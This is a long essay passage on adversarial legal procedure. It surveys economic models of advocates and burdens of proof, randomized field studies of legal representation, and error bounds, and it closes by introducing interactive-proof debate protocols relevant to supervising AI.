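With a burden of proof, the judge can avoid this calculation. If he always acquits when the prosecution has proved nothing, he is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2, whatever the quality of the defence. This rule works badly when the prosecution is the weaker side. With *p* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.8, he frees 400 guilty defendants and his accuracy falls to 60%. Convicting when neither side has proved anything would restore accuracy to 90% but convict 100 innocent people. Anyone who considers a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal should reject that change.

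All this assumes that the prosecution cannot prove a false charge. Suppose instead that thief-takers can produce convincing fake proof against 150 of the innocent defendants, or 30%. The judge believes it unless the defence finds genuine proof of innocence, which it does as often in these cases as in others. He still acquits when neither side shows him anything, so 100 guilty defendants go free as before. With no defence, he also convicts all 150 innocent defendants, and accuracy is 75%. A defence that finds proof 20% of the time saves 30 of them and raises accuracy to 78%, while one that finds it 80% of the time saves 120 and raises accuracy to 87%. Every improvement in the defence now increases accuracy, even though the judge follows the right burden of proof.

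Evidence can be useful even if it can be faked. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models evidence whose cost depends on how the person behaved. A man who was at dinner with friends needs only a phone call to get them to testify, while a man who wasn't has to bribe somebody. Sanchirico is interested in deterring bad conduct, and he thinks finding the truth has no direct role in that, but the difference in cost would also help a judge who cared only about the truth.

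The judge is much worse off if the advocates offer only unsupported statements. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that consulting two experts with opposite biases always helps, but that a "cabinet of extremists" has no value. A lawyer who wants his client to win regardless of the truth is about as extreme as an expert can be. Two such lawyers contradicting each other without evidence would probably teach a judge nothing, even if they were equally capable.

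### Who will do the searching

The example took *p* and *d* as given. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, also began with parties who might or might not be informed, and compared adversarial procedure with one in which the arbitrator investigates. Shin found that adversarial procedure was strictly better even if the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator learn something from a contest that looks inconclusive.

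In the example above, *p* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.2, so the parties find proof half the time on average. An official who had a 50% chance of finding proof whether the defendant was guilty or innocent would be right 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the judge who hears the parties. But an official who found proof of guilt and innocence at the same unequal rates as the parties would also be right 90% of the time. So the example does not show that partisans are better than an official with the same abilities.

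A stronger reason to prefer partisans is that they may work harder. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) developed this argument in *Advocates*, and Beniers and colleagues restate it. A decision maker has to choose policy A, policy B or the status quo, and wants somebody to look for reasons in favour of each policy. He can't check how hard they look or tie their pay to the evidence in a contract, so he can pay them only according to his final decision.

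If a single investigator finds a reason for A and an equally good reason for B, the two cancel out, and the result is the same as if he had found nothing. Searching for the second reason may therefore lose him the reward for finding the first.

Suppose each search costs $1,000 and has a 40% chance of success. The investigator gets paid whenever the decision maker chooses A or B. Searching one side gives him a 40% chance of payment. Searching both raises it only to 48%, because he isn't paid if he finds reasons for both sides. The payment has to be at least $12,500 for those eight percentage points to cover the cost of the second search. At that rate, he receives $6,000 on average for $2,000 of work. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no payment would get him to search both sides.

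Two advocates cost much less. Each gets paid only if the decision favors his side, which happens 24% of the time if both search. A payment of about $4,167 is therefore enough to cover his $1,000 search cost, and the decision maker gets both searches for $2,000 on average.

This argument applies well to investigators who work only for a reward tied to the decision, but less well to a salaried magistrate who wants to get the answer right. In the 1973 experiment by Lind and colleagues, students working for the court bought about as many facts as partisans did, except when the partisan's evidence was unfavorable. People will apparently look for evidence on both sides when told to, at least when the stakes are small.

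The two advocates in the model have the same costs and chance of success, but the argument also holds when these differ. Each advocate must expect enough reward to make searching worthwhile, and a lawyer whose evidence is harder to find needs a higher fee. An appointed lawyer on a low flat fee earns the same whether or not he looks for an alibi witness.

Beniers and colleagues add that an advocate may stop searching when he learns what the other side has found. If there is already good evidence for A, the advocate for B can at best preserve the status quo, so he will continue only if he is rewarded for that outcome too. They suggest letting one side search first, so that the second advocate's reward can depend on what the first found. Criminal cases already follow a similar order, because the prosecution needs evidence before it can bring charges. By the same reasoning, a defence lawyer facing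 strong evidence needs a reason to work for a partial success, such as conviction on a lesser charge.

### When evidence costs one side more

These models come closest to representing a gap in skill or money when they give the two sides different costs, since a skilled lawyer with an investigator can get the same fact with less effort. Gul and Pesendorfer (2012), in *The War of Information*, study a cost difference in a contest over public opinion. Pesendorfer (2006), in a draft with the same title, sets out the mathematics and applies it to trials.

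The judge begins by thinking each side equally likely to be right. Unbiased evidence then arrives bit by bit for everyone to see, and whichever advocate is behind must pay to keep it coming. When that advocate gives up, the trial ends and the judge decides for the other side. Nobody knows the truth in advance, so the advocates learn at the same time as the judge.

Each advocate's persistence is a number between 0 and 1. An advocate with persistence 0.8 gives up when the judge thinks there is only a 10% chance that he is right. One with persistence 0.2 gives up at 40%. If the two persistences are *a* and *b*, then:

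accuracy = 1/2 + *ab* / (*a* + *b*)

When both advocates have a persistence of 0.5, accuracy is 75%. When one has 0.8 and the other 0.2, accuracy falls to 66%. The stronger advocate is right in half of all trials but wins 80% of them, and he is right in only 60% of the trials he wins.

This reverses the result of the proof example, where search rates of 0.8 and 0.2 gave 90% accuracy and two rates of 0.5 gave 75%. In that example, each party knew whether it had proof, so a judge could learn from its silence. In the war of information, the weak advocate knows no more than the judge, so the judge learns nothing when the advocate gives up, and the evidence the advocate would have gathered never appears. Equality between advocates therefore matters more for evidence that nobody has gathered than for evidence that one side already has.

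In the 2006 draft, an advocate whose cost rises gives up sooner, and his opponent, who now has a better chance of outlasting him, persists longer. Handicapping the stronger advocate can help the judge because the weaker one responds by producing more evidence, but this works only when the gap between them is large. Handicapping the weaker advocate always lowers accuracy, and so does handicapping the stronger one when the two are close. When the gap is extreme, even an equal tax on both sides can improve decisions.

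We can use the draft's payoff formulas to compare remedies. Advocates choose persistences of 0.8 and 0.2 only if the weaker one's costs are about 6.6 times the stronger one's. The following results come from solving for their new choices after costs change.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Double the stronger side's cost | 67% |
| Halve the weaker side's cost | 74% |
| Reduce the weaker side's cost to the stronger side's level | 85% |

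Handicapping the stronger side improves accuracy by only about one percentage point, far less than helping the weaker side does. Agmon proposes combining a guaranteed minimum of legal resources with a limit on what the richer party can spend. For accuracy, the minimum seems to be the valuable part, although the limit may be cheaper for the state and Agmon also defends it as fair. The calculation ignores the cost of producing the evidence.

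In *Information gatekeepers* (2011), Isabelle Brocas, Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey tested a similar model in a laboratory. Two adversaries could buy public information about an unknown fact to influence a decision. As predicted, people bought more when their own cost was low and when their opponent's cost was high. They departed from the predicted choice only 15% of the time, mostly by buying too much (at a rate of 39%) rather than too little (8%). Their behavior hardly changed over 40 rounds.

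This experiment fills part of the gap left by the 1973 one, which charged both sides the same price for facts. It supports the prediction that a cost difference has a compounding effect, because the side with higher costs cuts back while the other side does more. The excess buying suggests that a disadvantaged person may fight on longer than a purely calculating one would. But unlike lawyers, the subjects couldn't hide what they bought.

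### Tilting the burden of proof

The judge can also compensate for unequal costs by changing the standard each side has to meet. In the 2006 draft, the most accurate standard favours the advocate with the higher costs, so much that he wins more often than his opponent when both sides are equally likely to be right. Raising the standard for the side with lower costs makes that side pay for more of the evidence.

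This gives an accuracy-based reason to put the burden of proof on a prosecutor who has police and laboratories behind him, in addition to the usual reason that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. It doesn't justify a standard as high as proof beyond reasonable doubt, which could still lower accuracy overall. The same reasoning would put the burden on a wealthy company sued by a poor plaintiff, but civil courts normally put it on the plaintiff, rich or poor.

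The rule is also difficult to apply in practice, because the judge must commit in advance to ruling, in some cases, against the side he thinks is slightly more likely to be right. Once the evidence is in, he will be tempted to rule for that side instead, and if the advocates expect him to do so, the rule will no longer affect how much they search.

The draft reaches a different conclusion when the defendant knows whether he is liable. In the equilibrium it examines, an innocent defendant never gives up, however expensive the trial becomes. A guilty defendant sometimes gives up, so the judge treats continued resistance as a sign of innocence. Innocent defendants always win, and the rate of wrongful acquittals depends only on the plaintiff's or prosecutor's costs. Making the defence more expensive shortens the trial without making it less accurate.

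That conclusion depends on innocent people being able to fight indefinitely. A defendant who has run out of money, or who will lose his job if he stays in jail until trial, may plead guilty even if he is innocent. If courts treat giving up as evidence of guilt, as the model's judge does, the poorest innocent defendants will look guilty.

### When a second advocate does harm

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, showed that adding a second advocate can make a well-informed judge worse off, which never happens in the models discussed so far. Each expert in their model pays to search, then shows what helps him and hides the rest. Adding a second expert, even one with the opposite bias, can make both search so much less that the judge would prefer to hear just one.

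In an invented example, a drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Its manufacturer's payoff equals the probability the regulator assigns to the drug being safe. If the drug is safe, the manufacturer can spend *e*²/3 to find proof with probability *e*.

With no critic, the manufacturer chooses *e* = 0.5. A regulator who sees no proof puts the chance of safety at one third, so proof is worth two thirds to the manufacturer. The second case adds a critic who has the same costs and gains from the regulator's doubts. If neither side shows proof, the regulator thinks safety and danger equally likely, because the critic's silence counts in the drug's favour. Proof is now worth one half to the manufacturer, and both sides choose *e* = 0.375. A regulator who has to approve or ban the drug decides correctly 75% of the time with the manufacturer alone and about 69% with both.

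Two matched opponents have made the decision worse, but this result depends on the model's assumptions. If the regulator wanted to estimate the probability with the smallest squared error, he would do slightly better with both experts. Kartik and colleagues also stress that the result assumes each expert's benefit is proportional to the judge's belief. A criminal defendant cares mainly about whether he is convicted. If he is about to lose, he has little reason to save money in the hope that his opponent will accidentally help him. The result probably applies better to lobbying, or to disputes over the size of a payment, than to verdicts.

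The cost of showing or hiding evidence matters as well. In their 2026 paper, Kartik and colleagues hold the search fixed and look only at what parties disclose:

- If showing and hiding are both free, adding a second party leaves the first party's disclosure unchanged.
- If showing evidence is expensive, perhaps because lawyers must sort through thousands of documents, each party shows less when the other shows more. A second party can then leave the judge worse off, even if the two have opposite interests.
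- If hiding evidence is expensive, each party shows more when the other does, and a second party always helps.

Kartik and colleagues present this as a qualification to Shin's case for adversarial procedure. It also implies that judges and legislators can do more than match the advocates. They can also make disclosure easier and penalize concealment. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. Prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence under *Brady* has the same purpose, but it works this way only if prosecutors expect to be penalized for hiding evidence.

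A duty to disclose everything can discourage a party from looking for evidence. In Xu and Suen's *Investment in Concealable Information* (2012), a party who must reveal whatever he finds has no incentive to search, because good and bad discoveries average out to what the judge already believes and searching would gain him nothing on average. This objection applies to Frankel's proposed disclosure rule, and it is again strongest when the party's benefit is proportional to the judge's belief. A party who is going to lose on the existing evidence has a reason to keep looking even if he must reveal the results, since bad news can hardly hurt him.

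Fluet and Lanzi (2021) argue in *Cross-Examination* that cross-examination can reduce the search for evidence. In their main example, a patient harmed by a treatment sues the doctor. Careless treatment always causes the harm, while careful treatment causes it only in patients with an uncommon condition. Given the harm, there is a 68% chance that the doctor was careless, so without further evidence the patient wins.

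Half of such patients have an old medical record that shows whether they have the condition. A patient hides the record if it would hurt his case. The doctor can pay to search for the record, and a search finds it 70% of the time when it exists. The court then decides wrongly in 20.9% of cases.

If the doctor's lawyer can question the patient about hidden records, the questioning always makes a patient who is hiding one look bad, but it also makes some patients who have no record look bad. If the doctor kept searching, the error rate would stay at 20.9%, and some wrong verdicts for patients would become wrong verdicts for doctors. But he has no reason to keep searching when his lawyer can rely on questioning instead. The court realises that he has stopped and becomes more suspicious of any patient who produces no record. The lawyer can then get away with harsher questioning, which makes 92%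 of patients with no record look as if they are hiding one. The error rate rises to 33.4%, and patients win 37% of cases, down from 88%.

Fluet and Lanzi chose these numbers to make the effect visible, though their general model also predicts less searching and worse decisions. Nobody in the model can lie, so it leaves out the detection of fabrication, which may be what cross-examination does best. Barristers at the Old Bailey used it to expose paid thief-takers, and a judge who lost that protection might make many more errors. The result is therefore a reason to worry about questioning that merely suggests a witness is withholding something.

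They also consider letting the witness's own lawyer question him again afterwards. This gives the judge more information, but it may or may not improve decisions. Harris tried something like this with Cook at Gideon's retrial, but the judge stopped him.

### Spending by the side in the wrong

The economist Gordon Tullock made a simpler objection to adversarial procedure. In most disputes one side is wrong, and it hires lawyers too, so much of the money spent on adversarial trials pays people to mislead the judge. An official inquiry spends most of its money on people trying to find the answer. Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (2002) compares the two systems as contests in which each side spends money to win.

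Tullock's formula for a contest, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, gives a rough idea of the waste. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and each dollar spent by the side in the right counts three times as much as a dollar spent by the other, because the truth is easier to argue. If both pay the same rates for legal work, each does best by spending $18,750. The side in the right then wins 75% of the time, the same as if each had spent one dollar.

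If one side now gets legal work at half the price, it buys twice as much. The side in the right wins 60% of the time if its opponent has this advantage, and about 86% if it has the advantage itself. If wealth is unrelated to who is right, the average is 73%, so inequality lowers overall accuracy by only two percentage points. The difference is much larger for the individual party, who may care more about the gap between 60% and 86% than about the average. The example also assumes that legal work never uncovers evidence. If it does, some of the spending that Tullock would call waste pays for evidence the judge needs. How much legal work changes outcomes in practice is a question for the field studies of lawyers.

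*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) applies a version of the same formula to disputes where all the evidence is known and each side offers an interpretation of it, as opposing economists do in a merger trial. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits the evidence better, a side that exaggerates would lose to an opponent with a more accurate interpretation. Both sides therefore propose the best interpretation, and the court does as well as an expert inquisitor.

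A court that makes mistakes gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. When one side can exaggerate with less loss of credibility than the other, the decision leans on average towards the side with the more extreme and less likely account. This can happen even if neither side has better experts. The bias shrinks as evidence accumulates or the court gets better at comparing the accounts. If one account fits the evidence four times as well as the other, a court that chooses each account with probability proportional to its fit picks the better one 80% of the time. A court twice as sensitive, choosing in proportion to the square of fit, picks it 94% of the time.

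A judge who can't evaluate the interpretations might split the difference, in which case unequal searching matters again. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model adversarial decisions as depending on the most favourable piece of evidence each side can produce, and inquisitorial decisions as using the average of a neutral sample. They find that neither system is always better. Suppose honest estimates of a loss are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. If each side commissions nine and shows only the one that helps it most, the plaintiff's will average $90,000 and the defendant's $10,000, with a midpoint of $50,000. If the defendant can afford only one estimate, it will average $50,000, and the midpoint rises to $70,000. A judge who knew that the plaintiff had commissioned nine estimates could correct for this, which is a good reason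 to require parties to disclose how many experts they consulted.

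## What lawyers change in real cases, 1990s to 2026

Tullock's formula assumes that more legal work wins more cases. Researchers have tested this dozens of times by comparing people who had lawyers with people who did not, but the two groups differ before the lawyers do anything. Tenants with strong defences may find it easier to get a lawyer, which makes lawyers look more effective than they are. The bias can also run the other way, because tenants in desperate trouble may search harder for a lawyer.

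Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed the American research on civil cases and judged only two earlier studies credible, both of which assigned offers of a lawyer at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in the strength of their cases and everything else, so it is the closest anyone can get to rerunning the same case with a different advocate. A lottery is also a fair way to allocate lawyers when there are too few. A researcher interviewed in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, an episode of the podcast Proof Over Precedent, persuaded a programme in Memphis to use one because the programme could not help all of the thousands of tenants who faced eviction there each month.

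### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

The most useful study of unequal advocates compares two kinds of lawyer facing the same prosecutors. From April 1993, a court clerk in Philadelphia logged people charged with murder who could not afford a lawyer, and assigned every fifth one to the Defender Association, a non-profit public defender's office. Judges chose private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) followed 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups were similar in age, race, neighbourhood and most of their criminal history, as expected if the assignment was effectively random.

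Many defendants later changed lawyers because they hired their own or the public defender had a conflict of interest, such as having once represented a witness. At the formal arraignment, 59.2% of defendants assigned a public defender still had one, and 15.5% of the others had acquired one. The assignment therefore raised a defendant's chance of having a public defender by about 44 percentage points. To estimate the effect of having a public defender, Anderson and Heaton in effect divided the difference in outcomes between the two assigned groups by 0.44. For example, 19.5% of defendants assigned a public defender received life sentences, compared with 26.2% of the others. Dividing that 6.7-point difference by 0.44 implies that having a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by about 15 percentage points.

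Their preferred estimates also adjust for the charges and the defendant's background:

| Outcome | Assigned a private lawyer | Assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | 11 points lower |
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | no clear change |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | 2.6 years shorter |
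| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | 21 points higher |

The estimates for sentences are much more reliable than the one for murder convictions. Without the adjustments, the effect on murder convictions falls to 5 points, which could easily be due to chance, while the effect on life sentences hardly changes. Death sentences were too rare to show any difference.

Anderson and Heaton also analysed the same cases as most earlier researchers had, by comparing defendants according to the lawyer they had. The effect on murder convictions disappeared, and the effect on life sentences shrank to about 5 points. Researchers using only this method would have concluded that the choice of lawyer mattered little for these defendants.

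To find out why the public defenders did better, Anderson and Heaton interviewed twenty judges and defence lawyers, who most often cited preparation. (Anderson had worked for the Defender Association, in a different unit, during most of the study period.) A private lawyer received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial or $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. He therefore earned nothing extra for visiting his client, but considerably more if the case went to trial. He needed a judge's permission to pay for an expert or investigator and depended on judges for his next appointment, so he had reasons not to antagonise them.

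The public defenders were salaried and worked in pairs on every murder case from the start, with investigators and with specialists who looked into the defendant's life for reasons to reduce the sentence. They spent long hours with clients, who then trusted them enough to accept plea bargains that were in the clients' interest. One private lawyer thought time with the client "highly overrated". Another described how a lawyer working alone comes to overestimate the strength of his theory of the case, an error that a colleague on the same case can correct. Simon and colleagues found a similar effect in the laboratory.

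Some of the people interviewed thought the private lawyers were at least as good in the courtroom. If they were right, the gap came mostly from resources and incentives, and better cross-examination would not have closed it. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts this, since the flat fee did not reward searching for evidence. Clients of the weaker lawyers had little recourse afterwards, because the *Strickland* minimum concerns a lawyer's errors in a particular case, and the gap is a difference in average outcomes.

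### Tenants with and without lawyers

In *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001) tested what happens when a side without a lawyer gets one. They studied Manhattan's Housing Court, where landlords sue tenants for unpaid rent. A 1993 estimate put legal representation in the city's Housing Court at 98% for landlords and 12% for tenants.

A paralegal approached poor tenants waiting in line at the court, and a legal aid lawyer checked that they faced eviction and would benefit from help. The lawyer then opened a numbered envelope that determined whether the tenant would be offered a lawyer or go back to the same place in the line. The study covered 268 tenants, half in each group:

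| | Offered a lawyer | Not offered one |
|---|---|---|
| Actually had a lawyer | 56% | 4% |
| Failed to appear or defaulted | 16% | 28% |
| Judgment against the tenant | 32% | 52% |
| Motions filed after judgment | 13% | 29% |
| Average length of the case | 111 days | 82 days |

The abstract reports a larger gap, with judgments against 22% of tenants who had lawyers and 51% of those who did not. Those percentages fit a direct comparison of the 80 tenants who ended up with lawyers and the 188 who did not, which brings back the selection problem. The 20-point difference between the assigned groups is the safest figure. Dividing it by the difference in representation, as in Philadelphia, would give an effect of about 38 points, but that is probably too high because some tenants who were offered a lawyer and never got one may have received advice or a paralegal's help instead.

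These results are impressive because most of the lawyers were volunteers from corporate firms who knew little housing law and handled one or two of these cases, though legal aid specialists supervised them closely. The court had also picked the three judges for their fairness and willingness to help tenants without lawyers, yet supervised beginners still made a large difference. This is some of the best field evidence that a passable advocate is much better than none, at least for the client. The average tenant would probably gain less, since the lawyers had screened the tenants for cases in which they could help.

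The legal aid lawyers told Seron and colleagues that they thought four tasks had mattered: working out how much rent the tenant actually owed, getting it reduced where the landlord had not made repairs, negotiating more time to pay, and pressing the welfare agency when it had paid too little or sent the money to the wrong landlord. The first two give the court a more accurate picture of the debt, while the last two help the tenant without correcting any mistake about it.

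### Where an offer of help made no clear difference

Greiner and Pattanayak ran a trial with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a supervised, student-run law office. Between 2008 and 2010, 207 people in the Boston area asked the bureau for help with a hearing about unemployment benefits, and a random draw determined who got an offer. Of those offered help, 76% won, compared with 72% of the others. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but Greiner and Pattanayak could not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Their 95% interval for the effect of an offer ran from 6 points worse to 9 points better after statistical adjustment, and up to 16 points better without it.

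The offers delayed the hearings by about two weeks on average, because the students needed time to prepare. Claimants who had been wrongly refused benefits therefore waited longer for their money.

The trial does not show that lawyers are useless at these hearings, because many claimants in both groups had representation: more than nine in ten of those who got an offer, and about 39% of those who didn't. Greiner and Pattanayak also tried to estimate the effect of having a representative, as opposed to an offer of one, but the interval ran from 14 points worse to 23 points better, and they called the interval useless.

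There are also good reasons why the benefit might really have been small. An official had already collected documents from both sides. The judge questioned each witness first, and the ban on hearsay did not apply. The issue was usually a narrow one, such as whether the claimant had quit or been fired. The people who rang the Bureau may also have been unusually capable or had unusually strong cases, since those who appealed without an offer won 65% of the time, compared with 47% of claimants in Massachusetts as a whole.

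One of the students' tactics shows why a win is a poor measure of truth. A student usually wrote to the employer for its file on the claimant, but sometimes had the claimant ask for it instead, to avoid reminding the employer of the hearing. If the employer then failed to appear, the claimant was more likely to win and the judge had less evidence.

Greiner and Pattanayak, with Jonathan Hennessy, also ran two trials in Massachusetts eviction cases to test whether full representation did more for tenants than limited help. The first, reported in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), took place in an ordinary district court. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who received only limited help. The second trial, in a specialised housing court, covered 184 cases, according to *Legal Representation and Housing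 Court Cases in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. The researchers found no clear advantage for full representation there.

Both courts were hearing eviction cases, so the type of case cannot explain the difference. Slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, in *Randomized Evaluation*, list several contrasts. In the housing court, most cases went straight to a housing specialist employed by the court, who investigated and pushed the parties to settle. If they didn't, the judge also pressed them to settle. In the district court, the legal aid office sought out tenants early and screened them, and its lawyers were "aggressive, confrontational, scary".

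An official who investigates may do part of the absent lawyer's work, which would explain why lawyers had small effects in the specialised housing court and at the unemployment hearings. A sympathetic judge does not seem to be enough, since the tenants in Manhattan had one and still benefited from having lawyers. But these are only four small trials, and the courts, the clients, the lawyers and the help given to the comparison group all differed at once. The Massachusetts results could equally be explained by how aggressive the district court lawyers were or how they chose their clients.

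### When both sides hire a lawyer

None of these trials varied legal representation on both sides. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Orley Ashenfelter, David Bloom and Gordon Dahl, 2013) compares disputes in which both sides, one side or neither had a lawyer, mainly using data on public-sector wage disputes in New Jersey. Each side there submitted a final offer, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. A side with a lawyer did better when its opponent had none. When both had lawyers, each side won about as often as when neither did, but both had paid fees. Going without a lawyer still risked giving the other side the advantage.

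The parties chose whether to hire lawyers, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A union with a doubtful offer, for example, might have been more eager to hire one. The pattern still fits Agmon's assumption that better representation wins more cases and that one side's gain is the other's loss.

Two lawyers could cancel out in the share of wins and still change which cases each side wins, so the cancellation doesn't show that they add nothing. Suppose the union has the more reasonable offer in 50 of 100 disputes. Without lawyers, the arbitrator picks the more reasonable offer 60% of the time, whichever side made it. The union wins 30 disputes that it should win and 20 that it shouldn't. With lawyers on both sides, the arbitrator is right 80% of the time, and the union wins 40 that it should and 10 that it shouldn't. It wins 50 either way. It would also win 50 if the lawyers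 confused the arbitrator so badly that he in effect chose at random.

### Lawyers for everyone

Recent research on tenants has moved from small trials to whole cities. In 2017 New York began offering free lawyers to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line, starting in some neighbourhoods before others. In *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* (2023), Michael Cassidy and Janet Currie used this staggered start to measure the lawyers' effect, with court data from 2016 to 2019. Tenants who gained a lawyer through the programme were less likely to be ordered out by the court and owed less when they lost. This evidence is weaker than a lottery would provide, because the neighbourhoods could have been changing for other reasons, but it shows that the benefit in Manhattan in the 1990s did not depend on one closely supervised project.

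A programme of that size also changes how landlords behave. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the programme's arrival. Landlords apparently charged new tenants for the greater cost of evicting people. A trial with 268 tenants would not detect this, just as a study of four drug acquittals would not detect a change in police methods. The higher rents also don't show whether the courts became more accurate, because evictions cost landlords more whether lawyers stop unjustified ones or only delay justified ones.

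### How much error the differences imply

All these studies record who won, but hardly any record whether that was the right outcome. They still provide some evidence about accuracy. If comparable defendants get different results with different lawyers, some of the decisions must be wrong, and it is possible to calculate a minimum error rate.

Suppose a court assigns lawyers of type A and type B at random, so that the same share of each group, *g*, is truly guilty. Among A's clients, let *f* be the share who are innocent and convicted, and *m* the share who are guilty and escape conviction, both out of all A's clients. Then:

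A's conviction rate = *g* − *m* + *f*

A's conviction rate therefore differs from *g* by *f* − *m*. That difference cannot be larger, in either direction, than *f* + *m*, which is A's error rate. The same is true of B. If A's rate is no further from *g* than A's error rate, and B's is no further from *g* than B's error rate, then the two conviction rates can be no further apart than the two error rates added together:

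A's error rate + B's error rate ≥ the difference between their conviction rates

In Philadelphia, the estimated difference in murder conviction rates between the two kinds of lawyer was 11 percentage points, so the error rates in their cases must add up to at least 11 points. At least one kind of lawyer must therefore have had the wrong result in 5.5% of cases or more. Anderson and Heaton's headline figure, a 19% reduction, cannot be used in this formula because it expresses the 11 points as a share of the comparison group's 56.5% conviction rate.

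The bound does not show which lawyers the errors belong to, because nobody knows *g*. Take 1,000 comparable defendants with each kind of lawyer, of whom the courts convict 565 with private lawyers and 455 with public defenders. These are the fewest errors possible for different numbers of truly guilty defendants:

| Truly guilty, out of 1,000 | With private lawyers | With public defenders | Total errors |
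|---|---|---|---|
| 455 | 110 innocent convicted | none | 110 |
| 510 | 55 innocent convicted | 55 guilty not convicted | 110 |
| 565 | none | 110 guilty not convicted | 110 |
| 700 | 135 guilty not convicted | 245 guilty not convicted | 380 |

The conviction rates are identical whether the better lawyers save innocent people from a murder conviction, as in the first row, or help murderers avoid one, as in the third. The real number of errors could also be far higher in any row, because wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals offset each other in the conviction rate. For the same reason, the nearly equal rates of guilt on any charge are no evidence that those decisions were accurate.

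The 11-point figure is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about zero to 22, so the data barely exclude a minimum of no errors. The result for life sentences is firmer, with a difference of 16 points and an interval of roughly 7 to 25. In Pennsylvania, first- and second-degree murder carry life in prison, apart from the few death sentences, so a life sentence mostly reflects a finding about what kind of killing it was. If each of these defendants either did or did not commit one of those crimes, the courts misclassified many of them. Strictly, this applies only to defendants whose lawyer depended on the log, not to those who would have changed lawyers anyway.

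"Error" has a broad meaning here. Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty far more often, and Anderson and Heaton think many of them avoided a murder conviction by admitting a lesser crime. If a man committed murder and the prosecutor accepted such a plea, the result counts as an error in the bound, even though everyone involved may have known what he did. If an innocent man took the same deal, that is also an error, as is the murder conviction he might have received at trial. Part of the difference may also come from cases with no single right answer, because some killings are so close to the line between two offences that reasonable juries could classify them differently.

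The bound also assumes that the right answer is the same whichever lawyer a person gets. That is a fair assumption about a killing that happened before either lawyer arrived, but it fails in Housing Court. When a tenant's lawyer got the welfare agency to pay the overdue rent, a judgment against the tenant that would otherwise have been correct became incorrect. The 20-point difference in Manhattan therefore doesn't imply 20 points of error.

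To find out which lawyer's cases came out wrong, researchers need evidence of the truth from outside the trial. Bail hearings provide this imperfectly, because a judge deciding whether to hold a defendant is partly predicting whether he will return to court, and researchers can check that prediction for defendants who are released. *The impact of defense counsel at bail hearings* (Anwar, Bushway and Engberg, 2023) reports an experiment in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, where public defenders attended some first hearings and not others. With a public defender present, judges required money bail less often and fewer defendants stayed in jail, yet defendants were no more likely to miss their next hearing. Most of the additional people released evidently came back, so judges had been holding people without a defence lawyer who did not need to be held to ensure their return. Theft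 arrests did rise briefly, and a judge who also wants to prevent theft might count some of the releases as mistakes.

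## Proof protocols with competing provers, 1997 to 2026

Field researchers rarely know which verdicts were right. Computer scientists avoid this problem by studying questions with mathematically definite answers, so they can prove whether a weak judge will reach the right answer. They often start from an interactive proof, in which a judge with little computing power questions a powerful prover he does not trust. The judge should accept a true claim if the prover answers honestly, and reject a false one with high probability whatever she says.

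A colour-blind judge can run an interactive proof with two balls that look identical to him. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. The judge puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The judge can therefore learn the truth from one interested party who sees more than he does.

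In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a judge who questions a single prover can settle any question in a very large class called PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. "Polynomial" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube.

### What a second prover adds

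One benefit of competing provers is speed. In *Making Games Short* (1997), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian had two opposed provers with unlimited computing power argue before a judge limited to polynomial time. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the judge could then settle PSPACE questions in fewer rounds than with a single prover.

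The other benefit of using two provers, which matters more for supervising AI, is that the judge can check computations that rely on human judgment. Shamir's method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for a lawyer's opinion that a contract clause is clear. Theorists treat such an opinion as a black box, which answers questions but can't be inspected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem fails once a computation can consult a black box. With two provers, the judge can still find the answer, because the provers' dispute can direct him to the one question he needs to ask the box.

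### The 2018 proposal

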